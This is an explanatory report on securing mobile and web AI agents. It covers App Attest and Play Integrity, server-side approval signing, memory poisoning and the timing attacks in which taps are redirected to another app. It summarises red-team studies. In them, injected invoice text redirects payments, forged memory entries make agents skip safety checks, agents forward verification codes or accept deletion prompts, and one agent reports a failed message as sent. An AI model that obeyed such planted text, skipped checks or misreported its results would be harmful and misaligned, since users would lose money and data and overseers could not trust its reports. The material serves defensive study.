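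With Apple's App Attest, the app creates a cryptographic key in the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's hardware key store, and asks Apple to certify it. The app sends the certificate to the developer's server, which verifies it and stores the public half of the key. Before a sensitive request, the app asks the server for a one-time random value and signs it together with the request. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server should check the signature, the random value and a counter that must be higher than last time. The server also has to do the certificate check because, as Apple's *attestKey(_:clientDataHash:completionHandler:)* points out, a compromised app could falsify the result.

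Firebase App Check builds on these two systems. The phone obtains an attestation from Google or Apple and sends it to Firebase, which returns a token. The app attaches the token to its requests, and services that enforce App Check reject requests without a valid one. Since early July 2026, Firebase has turned on enforcement automatically for developers who set up its AI proxy through the guided process.

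An ordinary App Check token works repeatedly until it expires, which takes between 30 minutes and 7 days depending on the developer's settings (Firebase, 2025). An attacker who copied one could use it until it expires. Limited-use tokens last five minutes. With replay protection, Firebase also marks each token as used after checking it.

A maker can also use replay protection on its own server. Firebase marks a token as consumed only if the server requests this when verifying it, and the maker's code has to check whether the token was already consumed. Each check adds a network round trip, and Firebase's *Verify App Check tokens from a custom backend* recommends replay protection only for particularly sensitive operations. For the invoice assistant, that means paying invoices but not listing them.

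Single-use tokens also do not prevent double payments. The app gets a new token for each request, so if it sends the same payment twice, both requests arrive with valid tokens.

### What a valid attestation does not prove

Attestation considerably weakens the premise about altered apps. An invoice assistant rewritten by an attacker will usually fail the check, and the server can also detect and refuse a genuine but outdated version. The other two premises still hold, because even the genuine app lacks the current balance and its model processes invoices written by strangers.

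Suppose an invoice contains hidden text telling the assistant to pay a different account. The model follows this instruction, and the genuine app computes the hash of a request to send 120 euros to the attacker. Google signs the token, and the hashes match. Every step has worked correctly, because the attestation guarantees that nobody changed the request after the app created it but provides no evidence of why the app created it.

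A valid token does not prove that the user consented, because a thief or a child can produce one by opening the assistant on an unlocked phone.

Attestation also does not guarantee that what appears on the screen is trustworthy. Google's system offers an optional verdict on whether other running apps have permission to capture the screen, draw over it or control the device, which could reveal the kind of app behind the faint-text attack. But the verdict does not show whether an app is misusing its permission. It also leaves out accessibility services that Google has reviewed, and it would not detect an attack that needs no permission.

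Attackers can also get valid tokens from real phones. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes abusers who generate large numbers of attestations on genuine devices and pass them to bots running elsewhere. The server can check how many tokens a phone has requested in the past hour. Apple provides an approximate count of the keys it has certified for an app on one device over 30 days. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) presents this count as a way to spot a phone acting as a broker for others. These counts expose large operations more readily than one person who carefully attacks a few accounts. Google advises developers not to use Play Integrity as their only defence against abuse.

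All of these systems need a connection at some point. Play Integrity can produce a standard token on the phone once the app has prepared for it, but both the preparation and reading the token need Google's servers. Apple has to certify a new key online, and the random value for each signed request comes from the app maker's server. This matters little for a payment when there is no signal, because the payment could not reach the server either.

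Google's *Make a classic API request* warns that an unstable connection or an overloaded phone can make a trustworthy device fail its integrity check. For background work, Google's *Handle Play Integrity API error codes* recommends a few retries with increasing delays, starting at five seconds. If three retries fail, it advises developers to treat the phone as having failed every check. The server may therefore be unable to distinguish a legitimate user with a poor connection from an attacker.

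### Agents that operate other companies' apps

This assumes that the agent sends its requests to a server its maker controls. An agent that operates another company's app through its screen sends taps instead, and these reach the app without passing through a gateway.

When an agent acts in another company's app, that company's server still provides some protection. If the agent taps "Pay" in a banking app, the bank checks the balance, the limits and the account as usual. But the bank can no longer assume that a person pressed the button. Until now, a tap on a confirmation screen has been reasonable evidence that the user agreed to what was on it.

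Doubao Mobile Assistant, from the Chinese company ByteDance, is a prominent agent of this kind. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) describes it as deeply integrated into the Nubia M153 smartphone, where it reads the screen and simulates touches instead of using the apps' official interfaces. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao from the outside and sorted the dangers into four dimensions: agent identity, external interface, internal reasoning and action execution.

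Apps cannot distinguish the user's touches from the agent's, and the agent cannot reliably distinguish a genuine app from a copy. When researchers asked Doubao to open WeChat or Gmail, it opened fake versions of them.

The external interface covers what the agent reads. In one test, the user asked Doubao to check a recent email, which contained a phishing link. When the link failed to open in the email app, the agent copied the address and visited the site in the browser without warning the user.

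The researchers attacked Doubao's internal reasoning with a malicious app that had permission to draw over other apps and use Android's accessibility features. Doubao runs its tasks on a hidden second display. When Gmail opened there, the malicious app showed a false message about a slow network and a refresh button. A person using Gmail on the normal screen would not have seen it. Doubao treated the message as genuine and pressed the button. The malicious app could have redirected that press to something else, such as confirming a subscription.

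Doubao's permissions let it read the screen, inject touches and run other apps on its hidden display, so anyone who took over the agent would effectively control the phone. Doubao refused to transfer money or delete emails, and it could not take screenshots of pages that apps had marked as secure. But when a user asked it to forward a recent message, it sent a verification code to another contact without comment.

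Zou and colleagues propose a replacement called Aura. A system agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan, but it cannot operate other companies' apps. Each app supplies its own agent, which carries out its part of the plan inside that app's sandbox. All messages between the agents pass through an agent kernel, a protected component of the operating system that verifies each agent's identity, screens incoming text and pauses sensitive actions for a check. If the phone's software fails a test at startup, the kernel does not load and no agent can run.

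The kernel acts as a tool gateway on the phone, with similar rules. Aura labels all data from websites, other apps and the clipboard as tainted, along with anything the agent derives from it. Before a sensitive action such as a payment can use tainted data, the user has to approve it on a confirmation card. The invoice assistant would have to show a card for almost every payment, since the payee and the amount come from the invoice.

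A language model checks other sensitive actions against the user's request and either allows them or asks the user. In Aura's optional faster mode, once one type of action has passed this check, later actions of that type go ahead while the check runs in the background. That may be acceptable for reading contacts, but a warning about a payment would arrive after the money had been sent.

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from an existing test set, MobileSafetyBench. The low-risk tasks tested whether the agent could do ordinary jobs such as booking a ticket, and the high-risk tasks measured how often it carried out harmful instructions.

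| System | Low-risk tasks completed | Harmful instructions carried out | Average time per low-risk task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Standard | 26 of 35 | 19 of 45 | 441 seconds |
| Doubao Pro | 27 of 35 | 18 of 45 | 513 seconds |
| Aura | 33 of 35 | 2 of 45 | 69 seconds |

The gap is large, but it is weak evidence for Aura's security design. Doubao was a commercial product that operated real app screens. Aura ran on a simulated phone with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and called mock interfaces that returned clean results. For Aura to work with real apps, developers would need to build such interfaces, and they may not want to.

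Only 10 of the 45 high-risk tasks tested attacks by outsiders, in the form of injected instructions, and both versions of Doubao resisted all 10. Their failures came from the other 35, which tested the agent's judgement about harmful content, private information or bias. In one, the user asked for help completing a memo about making illegal chemicals. Refusing is desirable, but it does not show whether a kernel would stop a forged invoice. Zou and colleagues' demonstrations with fake apps and false messages are more relevant to that danger, but they did not report running those attacks against Aura.

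The tests support replacing taps with structured calls. On a phone without a SIM card, both versions of Doubao reported a message as sent although the screen showed that it had failed. A structured call would have returned a failure code, and it would also give a gateway something to check. Until more apps offer such calls, the safest course for an agent that operates the screen is to leave the privileged step to the user, as Gemini does with the final payment and Doubao does by refusing transfers.

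### What server-side control costs users

A gateway receives the details of every action it checks. Its log of payments, payees and refused requests is sensitive, and a thief who broke into the server would find the records of all its users. Aura keeps its log encrypted on the phone and lets the user delete entries, which is better for privacy. Aura can export a signed summary as evidence, but a log the user controls is less useful to a shop in a refund dispute with that user.

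Makers can collect less data without giving up the check. To decide on the invoice, the gateway needs the payee, the amount and the user's limits, but not the rest of the conversation or a screenshot. It can also delete detailed entries once the dispute period has passed. An attacker who controlled the gateway could still approve payments as well as read about them, which is a reason for the payment service to enforce its own limits.

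Device checks also limit people's freedom to use their own phones as they wish. Someone who roots a phone to remove unwanted software, or who installs an unofficial version of Android, may fail Google's check without having done anything wrong. In May 2025 Google began to require hardware-backed proof for the standard device verdict on Android 13 and later, and Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated the impact at about 0.4 per cent. That figure excludes people whose phones already failed before the change.

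This objection is stronger against attestation than against server-side decisions. A gateway can check whether an account may pay 120 euros without identifying the phone that sent the request. If the owner has modified the assistant to read invoices aloud, the gateway can still serve it safely within the account's limits. However, the gateway cannot distinguish that app from a copy that a criminal altered and persuaded the user to install. Attestation can at least show that neither app is the original.

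A server can still accept requests from a phone that fails attestation. Google suggests responses such as allowing the request, allowing it with limits, or first testing that the requester is human. The invoice assistant could let an unattested app list invoices and pay familiar suppliers up to a small daily amount, and require separate confirmation through the user's bank before paying anyone new.

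## Conversation history, approvals and memory kept on the phone

A tool gateway can check an invoice payment against the user's balance because the server holds the balance. Other information reaches the server only if the phone sends it. When the train leaves the tunnel and the user reopens the assistant, the phone may send back the whole conversation, including the invoice the agent read and the user's tap on "Approve". Client-held state is information like this, which the server relies on but the phone stores or sends. It includes chat history, approvals and memory (notes an agent saves in one session and reads in a later one).

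### Why apps keep records on the phone

A language model retains nothing between requests. OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is independent, so the phone or a server has to supply the earlier messages each time the user sends a new one. If the phone, which already has those messages, sends them each time, the app's maker needs no database of conversations, and any copy of the server program can answer any request. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announces a new version of a standard for connecting AI applications to tools, lists as a benefit that the copies no longer need shared storage.

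Web developers made the same choice long before AI agents. Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, stores a visitor's session data in a browser cookie by default.

Saving the chat on the phone also helps the user, who can reread the invoice in the tunnel and resume the conversation after the operating system kills the app.

### What the phone sends with each message

The AI SDK, a toolkit from the company Vercel for building AI apps, works this way in its standard chat setup. As AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* explains, the server keeps no conversation between requests and rebuilds it from the messages that the client sends each turn. When the user of the invoice assistant approves the payment, the request would contain:

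- the user's question and the assistant's earlier replies
- the call to the tool that reads invoices, and its result (120 euros, unpaid, the payee's account number)
- the payment the model proposed, with its amount and payee
- a record that the user approved this payment

The server produced most of these records, but once they have been on the phone, each is only data supplied by the phone. The tool result may be a day old, or somebody may have edited it. The approval record cannot show who pressed the button or what amount was on the screen. The model cannot check any of this, so it treats the whole list as an accurate account of what happened.

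TLS does not protect against history altered on the phone, because the phone is one end of the encrypted connection. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, guidance from another agent framework, says developers can trust history that their own application produced and saved where only it can write, but should treat history taken from a request as untrusted.

False records can come from accidents or forgery. After an accident, the conversation should be recovered so that an honest user does not lose it, but the server should refuse a forgery. In 2026, agent frameworks released fixes to stop treating client-sent records as genuine, including one in Vercel's AI SDK release *ai@7.0.0-canary.170*.

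### Three accidents

Suppose a user has the assistant on a work phone and a personal phone, pays the invoice from the work phone, and later asks the assistant on the personal phone what still needs to be paid. The history saved on the personal phone still shows the invoice as unpaid, so the model may answer wrongly or propose a second payment. The gateway would block that payment, but nothing would correct a wrong answer.

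Storing a single conversation on a server avoids this. OpenAI gives each stored conversation an identifier that a developer can use across sessions and devices. The phone then has to stop sending the full history. Mastra, another agent framework, warns that if the phone sends the full history and the server also loads its own copy, messages appear twice, both in storage and in the text the model reads.

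When the client disconnects mid-reply, a server using the AI SDK stops the model by default, and the AI SDK's *Chatbot Message Persistence* warns that the conversation may end up in a "broken state". The history might then contain a sentence announcing a payment, followed by a payment call with half its arguments.

To prevent this, the server can read the model's reply to the end and save it even if the phone disconnects. The guide also advises storing whether each request is complete, so that an app that reconnects early doesn't treat a partial reply as complete. Cloudflare's *Chat agents* describes a service that saves messages automatically and resumes interrupted replies. These measures don't show whether a payment sent just before the connection dropped went through.

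Old versions of the app can cause the third accident. Suppose the developer switches the payment tool from euros to cents, and a phone that has not updated sends back an approval for "120". A server that converted this to the new format might pay 1.20 euros instead of 120, and with a different change it might pay far too much. The AI SDK checks old approvals against the tool's current definition. If the history lacks the original input, and the check fails or would change the approved value, the SDK rejects the approval. The user then has to approve again, which is a minor inconvenience.

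Rejecting old chat history does more harm than rejecting an old approval. When saved messages no longer match the current tools, the AI SDK's sample code starts with an empty history, although a comment in it suggests converting the messages instead. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, recommends putting a version number in the stored format and keeping old keys for as long as an old record may legitimately return. That can be a few minutes for an approval but years for chat history on a phone that nobody updates, so a developer who wants to preserve old conversations has to keep writing conversion code.

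### How the server can check what comes back

The simplest remedy is for the server to keep its own log of the conversation. The phone sends only the newest message and the conversation's identifier, and the server loads the rest. Knowing the identifier should not be enough to read a conversation, so the server also has to check that the conversation belongs to the signed-in user. The AI SDK's guide leaves authorisation out of its example, so a developer who copies the code has to add this check.

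If the phone does keep the records, the server can sign them first. It computes a short code from the record and a secret key that never leaves the server. Anyone who changes the record without the key cannot produce a matching code. The AI SDK can sign approvals this way, and the invoice payment would go as follows:

1. The model proposes paying 120 euros to the plumber, and the maker's policy requires the user's approval.
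2. The server signs the tool's name, an identifier for this particular call and the exact arguments, and sends the signature to the phone with the approval request.
3. The user approves, and the phone sends back the history with the approval and the signature.
4. The server checks the signature. If the amount or the payee has changed, the check fails and no money moves.
5. The server checks the arguments against the tool's current definition and applies its current policy again. If the user's employer has withdrawn the right to pay invoices in the meantime, the server refuses, even though the signature is valid.

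Signing is optional. Unless the developer supplies a secret, the server performs only the last step and cannot verify that it issued the approval request. The documentation recommends signing for tools that spend money, change data or reach private resources.

An approval should also expire and work only for the user who received it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) covers both. When a tool needs a confirmation, the server ends the request and returns its question along with its sealed state. The phone asks the user, then resends the original request with the answer and the sealed state. The specification requires servers to treat the returned state as attacker-controlled. It recommends sealing the user's identity, a short expiry time and a hash of the request into that state.

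The standard's Python code, documented in Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, does all of this. By default a package lasts 600 seconds and works only for the same tool, arguments, user and service. The code encrypts the package so the phone cannot read it, and refuses the request if any check fails or the checking code crashes. A user who spends 15 minutes in a tunnel therefore has to confirm a payment again, which is reasonable because the balance or the invoice may have changed in that time.

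In both systems the seal proves that the server requested approval for this payment, but not that a person gave it, because the phone supplies the answer. An altered app can therefore approve what the server proposed, though it cannot change the payee or the amount. For a large payment, the server needs a confirmation that does not depend on the app, such as one through the user's bank.

### What happens when an agent's memory is corrupted

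*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a good model would notice a false record, which might spare developers the work of signing and logging. The tests used two open-source agents that operate websites, Browser-use and Agent-E, both running on GPT-4o. The researchers could change only what the agent had stored about its task, not the user's request, the web pages, the agent's code or its standing instructions. For Agent-E, the stored information was the plan it had written for itself.

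The first test used Agent-E and four kinds of attack, with 15 cases of each kind and five runs per case. Some injected steps were unrelated to the user's task, and others were on the same subject. For requests to send the user's private data to an outside site, the researchers also tried steps that led gradually from the task to the disclosure.

| Aim of the false plan | Unrelated step | Step on the same subject | Gradual chain of steps |
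|---|---|---|---|
| Give a wrong fact | 0% | 18.7% | not tested |
| State a chosen opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | not tested |
| Send private data to an outsider | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |

Agent-E resisted false facts fairly well, probably because the web pages it visited contradicted them, but it had no similar way to check opinions. An invoice assistant would be vulnerable in the same way wherever its memory is the only source of information, such as whether the user prefers to pay a particular supplier early.

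The second test covered both agents on 45 tasks across nine domains, and every attack tried to extract the user's name, birth date and address. Without defences, attacks through web pages and attacks through the stored plan or memory each succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then added two common defences, safety rules in the agent's instructions and markers that labelled web content as data. With both in place, far fewer attacks through web pages succeeded, but attacks through the stored plan or memory still succeeded in 46 per cent of cases against Agent-E and up to 63 per cent against Browser-use.

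The defences failed because they addressed text from outside, while the agents took the false steps to be their own. The experiment assumes that the attacker already has access to the store. On a phone, the attacker could be the owner, a thief or another app that can reach badly protected files. The experiment also used browser agents on a 2024 model, so its results are only a rough guide to the rates for a phone assistant today.

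Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested a subtler kind of false memory. Their entries contained no instructions, only claims that the agent had already carried out a safety check, which were meant to make it skip the check next time. In a simulated medical-records agent, these entries made all three tested models import patient data without validating it in every one of 50 trials. GPT-4o-mini skipped the corresponding step in 52 per cent of trials as a question-answering agent and 48 per cent as a shopping agent. In both roles, it could see competing evidence, such as several product listings, when it decided.

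A keyword filter made no difference. A defence that discards memories disagreeing with the majority failed completely on medical records, because the attackers had added enough false entries to form the majority. Karamchandani and colleagues built a detector that scores the wording of each entry. It cut the attack success rate to between 0 and 6 per cent, but they found that it gave little protection against an attacker who knew its rules and reworded the entries.

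Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, confirmed this. The entries they reworded by hand fooled GPT-4o in at least 98 per cent of trials and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 44 per cent, whether or not the detector was running. When a language model did the rewording, 77 per cent of its entries fooled GPT-4o and 62 per cent fooled Llama, and the detector again made no difference. Rahman and Kim conclude that the danger grows as models improve. Three models, none of them recent, are thin evidence for a trend, but the result weakens the hope that a better model will notice reworded entries on its own.

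Rahman and Kim also tested signed memory, which stopped none of the attacks. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) found that server-side signatures cut the success of injected entries from 93–100 per cent to zero, but the two experiments assumed different attackers. Sharma's attacker wrote straight into the database without the server's key, while Rahman and Kim's controlled a component that had permission to write, so the server signed the false entries like any others. For the invoice assistant, a signature would detect a thief's edits to the memory file on the phone, but not a false note that the agent itself saved after reading a hostile email.

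Sharma proposes a second defence for that case. The system answers each question five times, each time using a random selection of memories, and gives the majority answer. With one false entry among about 20 genuine ones, the attack succeeded 8 per cent of the time. In a store about half that size, it succeeded 37.8 per cent of the time. The higher rate is probably more realistic for one person's assistant, which may hold few memories on any given subject. Running the model five times per question is also expensive.

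Another approach is to record where each memory came from. *MemLineage* (2026) signs entries with separate keys for the user, the agent and each permitted tool. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) treats the problem as one of authority rather than detection, so an entry from an untrusted source should never come to count as trusted. For example, if the agent copied a payee's account number from an email into its memory, the number would still count as coming from an email.

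Rahman and Kim's own remedy uses a separate log, rather than the agent's memory, to establish whether a safety check has run. Trusted code adds an entry whenever a check runs. If the agent proposes to skip a check because it remembers doing it, the system looks for an entry for the same subject and runs the check if there is none. No attack succeeded on any of the three models, and the system never blocked a skip that the log supported. The lack of successful attacks follows largely from the design, since rewording a memory does not add an entry to the log. The system protects only the decisions that the developer connects to it, and log entries need expiry dates so that an old check does not justify skipping all later checks on the same subject.

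The remedy also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the agent's code. A phone's owner can, so a mobile agent's log has to be on the server. Rahman and Kim compared the remedy with running every check every time, which was equally secure but never saved the agent any work. Rerunning the check is often good enough for an invoice, because asking the database whether the invoice is still unpaid takes almost no time and the gateway already does it for every payment. A log of completed checks is more useful when the check is slow or interrupts a person.

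### Privacy and offline use

Keeping the log on a server creates a new store of private conversations. Patlan and colleagues mention a publicly accessible database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek that exposed chats, API keys and internal access tokens. Users also depend on the maker to decide what is deleted and when. OpenAI, for example, keeps responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, but the 30-day limit does not apply to its longer-lived conversations.

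Storing memory on a server doesn't keep out false entries either. Karamchandani and colleagues recount that researchers used injected text to add false entries to ChatGPT's memory, and that OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw.

Privacy is a strong argument against logging everything on the server. The gateway does not need the conversation history, so that can stay on the phone. To check approvals, the server only has to record which ones it issued and whether they have been used. If the phone later sends a false history, the model may give a false answer, but the gateway still checks any payment against the server's records. Keeping the log on the phone limits what a later break-in at the maker could expose, though with a cloud model the text still passes through the maker's server whenever the user asks something.

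The offline objection is weaker because the phone can keep a copy of the server's log. The user can read this copy offline, and an agent running on the phone can use it to summarise an invoice. When the connection returns, the server's version takes precedence, and the phone submits any new entries as unverified claims, as it would a queued payment. Until then the copy can mislead the user, so the app should show when it last matched the server.

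### Server storage, signed records and encrypted records

A maker can keep the log on the server, leave signed records on the phone, or leave records there under encryption that also detects changes, as in the Model Context Protocol's Python code. In the table's two phone-based designs, the server stores only its keys.

| What can go wrong | Log on the server | Signed records on the phone | Encrypted records on the phone |
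|---|---|---|---|
| The phone's holder edits a record | Prevents | Detects | Detects |
| A thief reads the stored records on the phone | Prevents, if the app keeps no copy | No protection | Prevents |
| A break-in at the server exposes old conversations | No protection | Prevents | Prevents |
| The phone leaves out an inconvenient record | Prevents | Limited protection | Limited protection |
| The phone sends back an old, valid record | Prevents | No protection before expiry | No protection before expiry |
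| Two phones hold different histories | Prevents | No protection | No protection |
| The agent saves something false that it read | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Encryption suits records that the phone stores but doesn't need to read. OpenAI's models return their reasoning in encrypted form by default, for the developer to send back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter version, in which the API for Anthropic's newest models returns an error if anyone has changed the messages, tools or instructions before an encrypted block of reasoning. Anthropic introduced the check to stop other companies from extracting its models' reasoning, but it also ties the block to one exact history. An app that shortens old messages to save space can therefore trigger the error. If the user wants to read a record, the phone also needs a readable copy, which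 removes the encryption's protection against a thief.

The hardest of these problems to solve on the phone is that someone can put back an old record. *Replay attacks with cookie session* (James, 2007), a discussion of the same problem among Ruby on Rails developers, gives the example of a shop that stores a customer's credit in a cookie. The customer buys something, and the shop sends a new cookie with a lower balance. The customer then puts the old cookie back and has the credit again. Checking the shop's signature does not help, because the signature on the old cookie is genuine.

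The usual solution is for the server to put a one-time code in each record and refuse any code it has already accepted. James pointed out that the server then has to store the codes in a database, which defeats the purpose of keeping the data in a cookie. A reply in *Replay attacks with cookie session* nevertheless called such a code provably necessary wherever a returned record could do harm. The Model Context Protocol's 2026 specification warns that identity, expiry and a digest limit the opportunity for reuse but do not guarantee single use, so the server itself has to enforce the limit for any approval that must work only once.

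*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* tested one-time codes on tokens that authorise a tool call. The issuer refused all 452 used tokens when the researchers presented them again. Each token went back immediately to the same running program, so the test does not cover a server that has restarted or a second copy of the program that never saw the token. A maker with several servers therefore needs one shared list of used approvals.

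The same work protects stored memories in two ways. One design numbers each signed record and accepts it only if the number matches the server's count. The other refuses records more than 300 seconds old and keeps a list of those already used. That time limit suits approvals but would reject older memories, so long-term memory needs the counter or a log on the server.

The invoice assistant's shared list of used approvals can stay short. Approvals in the Python code expire after 600 seconds by default, so the server can delete each used approval after ten minutes and still refuse it as expired.

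## Acting on a screen that has changed

A ten-minute limit on approvals protects the server from old records, but an agent that works through the screen can act on information that is only seconds old and already wrong. In one case, the model correctly chose the "send" button, but the screen for an incoming call covered the button and received the tap.

The observation-to-action gap is the time between the agent capturing the screen and its tap taking effect. Agents act as if nothing relevant on the screen changes during this time. Qian and colleagues call this assumption visual atomicity, and nothing on the phone enforces it.

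Older software has the same weakness. A program may check that a file is safe and open it a moment later, and someone can swap the file in between. Security engineers call this pattern "time of check to time of use". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that operate web pages. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks and s₂ its state when the agent acts. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The action goes astray when

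s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

The second condition excludes harmless changes, such as the clock at the top of the screen moving on by a minute, because the tap still reaches the same button. It also covers cases in which the button never moves. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the agent is allowed to buy a ticket only if it costs 600 dollars or less. The page shows 500 dollars while the model is deciding and 700 by the time the agent presses "buy".

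People sometimes tap the wrong thing because the screen has changed, but they usually watch it until their finger lands. An agent typically gets one still image per step, so it can't see changes between images.

### How often an accident would hit a tap

Qian and colleagues timed five Android agents on three tasks, with ten trials of each. The average gap between observing the screen and acting ranged from 4.18 seconds for AutoGLM to 15.43 seconds for Mobile-Agent-v3. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports a mean gap of 6.51 seconds over ten desktop tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The model spends most of this time interpreting an image and choosing an action.

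Such gaps add up over a whole task. Suppose something unrelated, such as a call or an update prompt, changes the screen at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. An agent that takes 30 steps with a 10-second gap at each is exposed for 300 seconds, so the expected number of changes in that time is 300 ÷ 600 = 0.5. Because the changes are random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent.

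| Gap at each step | Total exposure over 30 steps | Chance of at least one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.5% |
| 4.18 seconds (shortest Android average) | 125 seconds | 19% |
| 10 seconds | 300 seconds | 39% |
| 15.43 seconds (longest Android average) | 463 seconds | 54% |
| 29 seconds (slow network, explained below) | 870 seconds | 77% |

The rate of one change every ten minutes is an assumption, and a busy phone's screen may change much more often. But a collision does not always cause harm, because many changes leave the target where it was.

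When the model runs on a server, a slow connection lengthens the gap because the model can't start until the screenshot arrives. Suppose the model needs 9 seconds and the screenshot is one megabyte (8 megabits). At 8 megabits per second, the upload takes one second and the gap is about 10 seconds. With a weak signal that carries 0.4 megabits per second, the upload takes 20 seconds and the gap grows to about 29. The agent is then twice as likely to have a collision on the same task.

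A dropped connection is worse. If the train enters a tunnel just after the upload, the model's answer may arrive minutes later and refer to a screen that is no longer displayed. The owner of a café hotspot can also lengthen the time between capture and tap on purpose by delaying the traffic. The app can store the capture time with each request and discard any tap that the model planned from an image older than a set limit.

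### When another app changes the screen on purpose

The calculation does not apply to an attacker, who can choose when the screen changes. Android lets one app bring another to the front without any special permission, for example when a restaurant's app opens a map. A hostile app can do this during the gap, so that a tap the agent meant for a harmless button lands on a sensitive one in a different app. Qian and colleagues call this action rebinding. The hostile app has no permission to send text messages or delete files, but the agent can operate apps that have it.

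Prompt injection plants text to change what the model decides. In the simplest form of action rebinding, by contrast, the model sees an ordinary screen with no hidden instructions and reasons correctly, but its tap still lands on the wrong target. Filters that look for malicious text and monitors that inspect the model's reasoning therefore have nothing to find. Qian and colleagues also submitted their test app to two services that run many malware scanners at once, and none of the 67 scanners on one or the 48 on the other flagged it.

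The attack works only if the user has installed the hostile app and asks the agent to do something in it. Qian and colleagues tested whether the app could make six open-source Android agents perform 15 actions that the user had not requested.

| Unrequested action | Agents that performed it, out of six |
|---|---|
| Grant access to photos; grant permission for notifications; install an app; take a photo; start a screen recording; send a text message; follow, like or post on social media; open a VPN; switch an alarm on or off | 6 |
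| Turn on Do Not Disturb; uninstall an app; edit a photo; share a photo | 5 |
| Delete all files | 3 |
| Buy something online | 3 (two others did not support the task) |

The attack worked on every agent when it needed only one misdirected tap. Its failures came mostly from longer sequences, and some were not due to the agents' caution. For example, two agents failed to delete the files partly because of where items were on that phone's screen. The researchers also chose target apps that keep their place when the user leaves and returns, so the longer attacks would work less well on apps that start over.

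The longer attacks were possible because the agents retried. After a stray tap, the agent's next screenshot shows an app it did not expect. The agents usually treated this as a glitch, returned to the original app and carried on, which gave the hostile app another chance to attack. In repeated trials, three agents returned every time, and two did so 45.7 per cent of the time. Developers build in this persistence so that an agent can keep working through pop-ups and network faults, which is useful when no app is hostile.

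After landing on a sensitive settings page, agents often worked through the remaining menus on their own and switched the setting on instead of returning. They reasoned that the app they were using needed it.

In these tests, restricting the agent to a list of permitted apps helped the attacker. The agent treated the unexpected app as an error and took the shortest way back to the permitted app, which was the hostile one. Qian and colleagues give examples from the agents' logs but no success rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also point out that making an agent pause to think before acting, which developers sometimes do for safety, lengthens the gap between reading the screen and acting on it.

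A restriction can still prevent the mistake if software enforces it by checking which app is in front just before the tap and refusing to tap if it is the wrong one. An instruction to the model affects only what the agent does after the tap has landed.

### Confirmation prompts that look expected

Android and many apps ask for confirmation before a destructive step, and an agent that reaches the wrong screen might be expected to refuse. Qian and colleagues tested this by showing six agents a prompt, unrelated to the user's request, that asked whether to delete all the selected files. Each agent saw the prompt ten times, and the agents accepted it in 1 of the 60 trials.

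The researchers then repeated the trials with different text on the screen the agent saw just before the prompt. The new text made a deletion look like a normal part of the job but contained no command to the agent. The agents accepted the prompt in 34 of the 60 trials. AutoGLM accepted it every time, and Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent each accepted it three times out of ten. Qian and colleagues describe the effect in their introduction as a rise from 0 to 100 per cent, but only AutoGLM reached 100.

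These trials make action rebinding harder to distinguish from prompt injection. The agent now misjudges the prompt because somebody wrote text to mislead it, so the model no longer reasons from accurate information. A filter that looks for commands would still miss the text.

The result also weakens the common argument that agents can be allowed to act because dangerous steps have confirmation prompts. Those prompts were designed for a person who remembers what they wanted to do. A prompt protects the user only if the user has to answer it and it names the action in full, such as "Delete 412 files?".

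### Screenshots altered before the agent reads them

A screenshot can also change before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the faint-text attack, found that four of the five open-source agents they tested saved each screenshot as a file in the phone's shared storage and then fetched it with a separate command. The gap between the two steps lasted from 50 to 500 milliseconds, averaging about 210. In that time, another app with permission to write to shared storage could alter the image.

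The researchers successfully altered the screenshot in 19 or 20 of 20 trials against each of the four agents. They counted a trial as a success if the model read the text or recognised the icon they had added, which is a weaker result than making the agent carry out a harmful task. In one complete demonstration, however, an altered screenshot led AppAgent to run the researchers' harmless test command on the computer controlling the phone. The fifth agent, MobA, was immune because it sends the screenshot straight to the computer without saving it on the phone.

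An altered screenshot can also defeat a confirmation step. Open-AutoGLM asks the user to confirm an action when its model classifies the action as sensitive, but a false image can make a payment look routine. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend basing confirmation requests on what the action does, not on the model's reading of the screen.

The news site The Hacker News examined the five projects' code on 17 July 2026 and found that the weak screenshot handling remained. Zidong Zhang told the site that the maintainers had not replied to the team's private emails, and that the team knew of no use of the techniques outside a controlled setting. The measured attacks need a malicious app on the phone, an agent in the middle of a task and Android's debugging mode turned on. Few ordinary users meet all three conditions. The study did not cover iPhones.

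MobA's design removes this weakness and adds almost no overhead. The longer gap, during model inference, is harder to close because the agent cannot act until inference finishes.

### Checking the screen again just before the tap

Instead of shortening the model's thinking time, the agent can look again when the model has finished. Xu built such a check for desktop agents. It runs between the model's decision and the click, and it needs no change to the model. It works in three layers, and any one of them can stop the click:

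1. The program takes a fresh screenshot and compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target with the same square in the original image. It uses a standard measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical images, and stops the click if the score is below 0.92. Harmless changes scored above 0.97 in Xu's calibration runs.
2. It compares the rest of the screen and stops the click if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels have changed noticeably. A clock or a blinking cursor changes less than 0.05 per cent.
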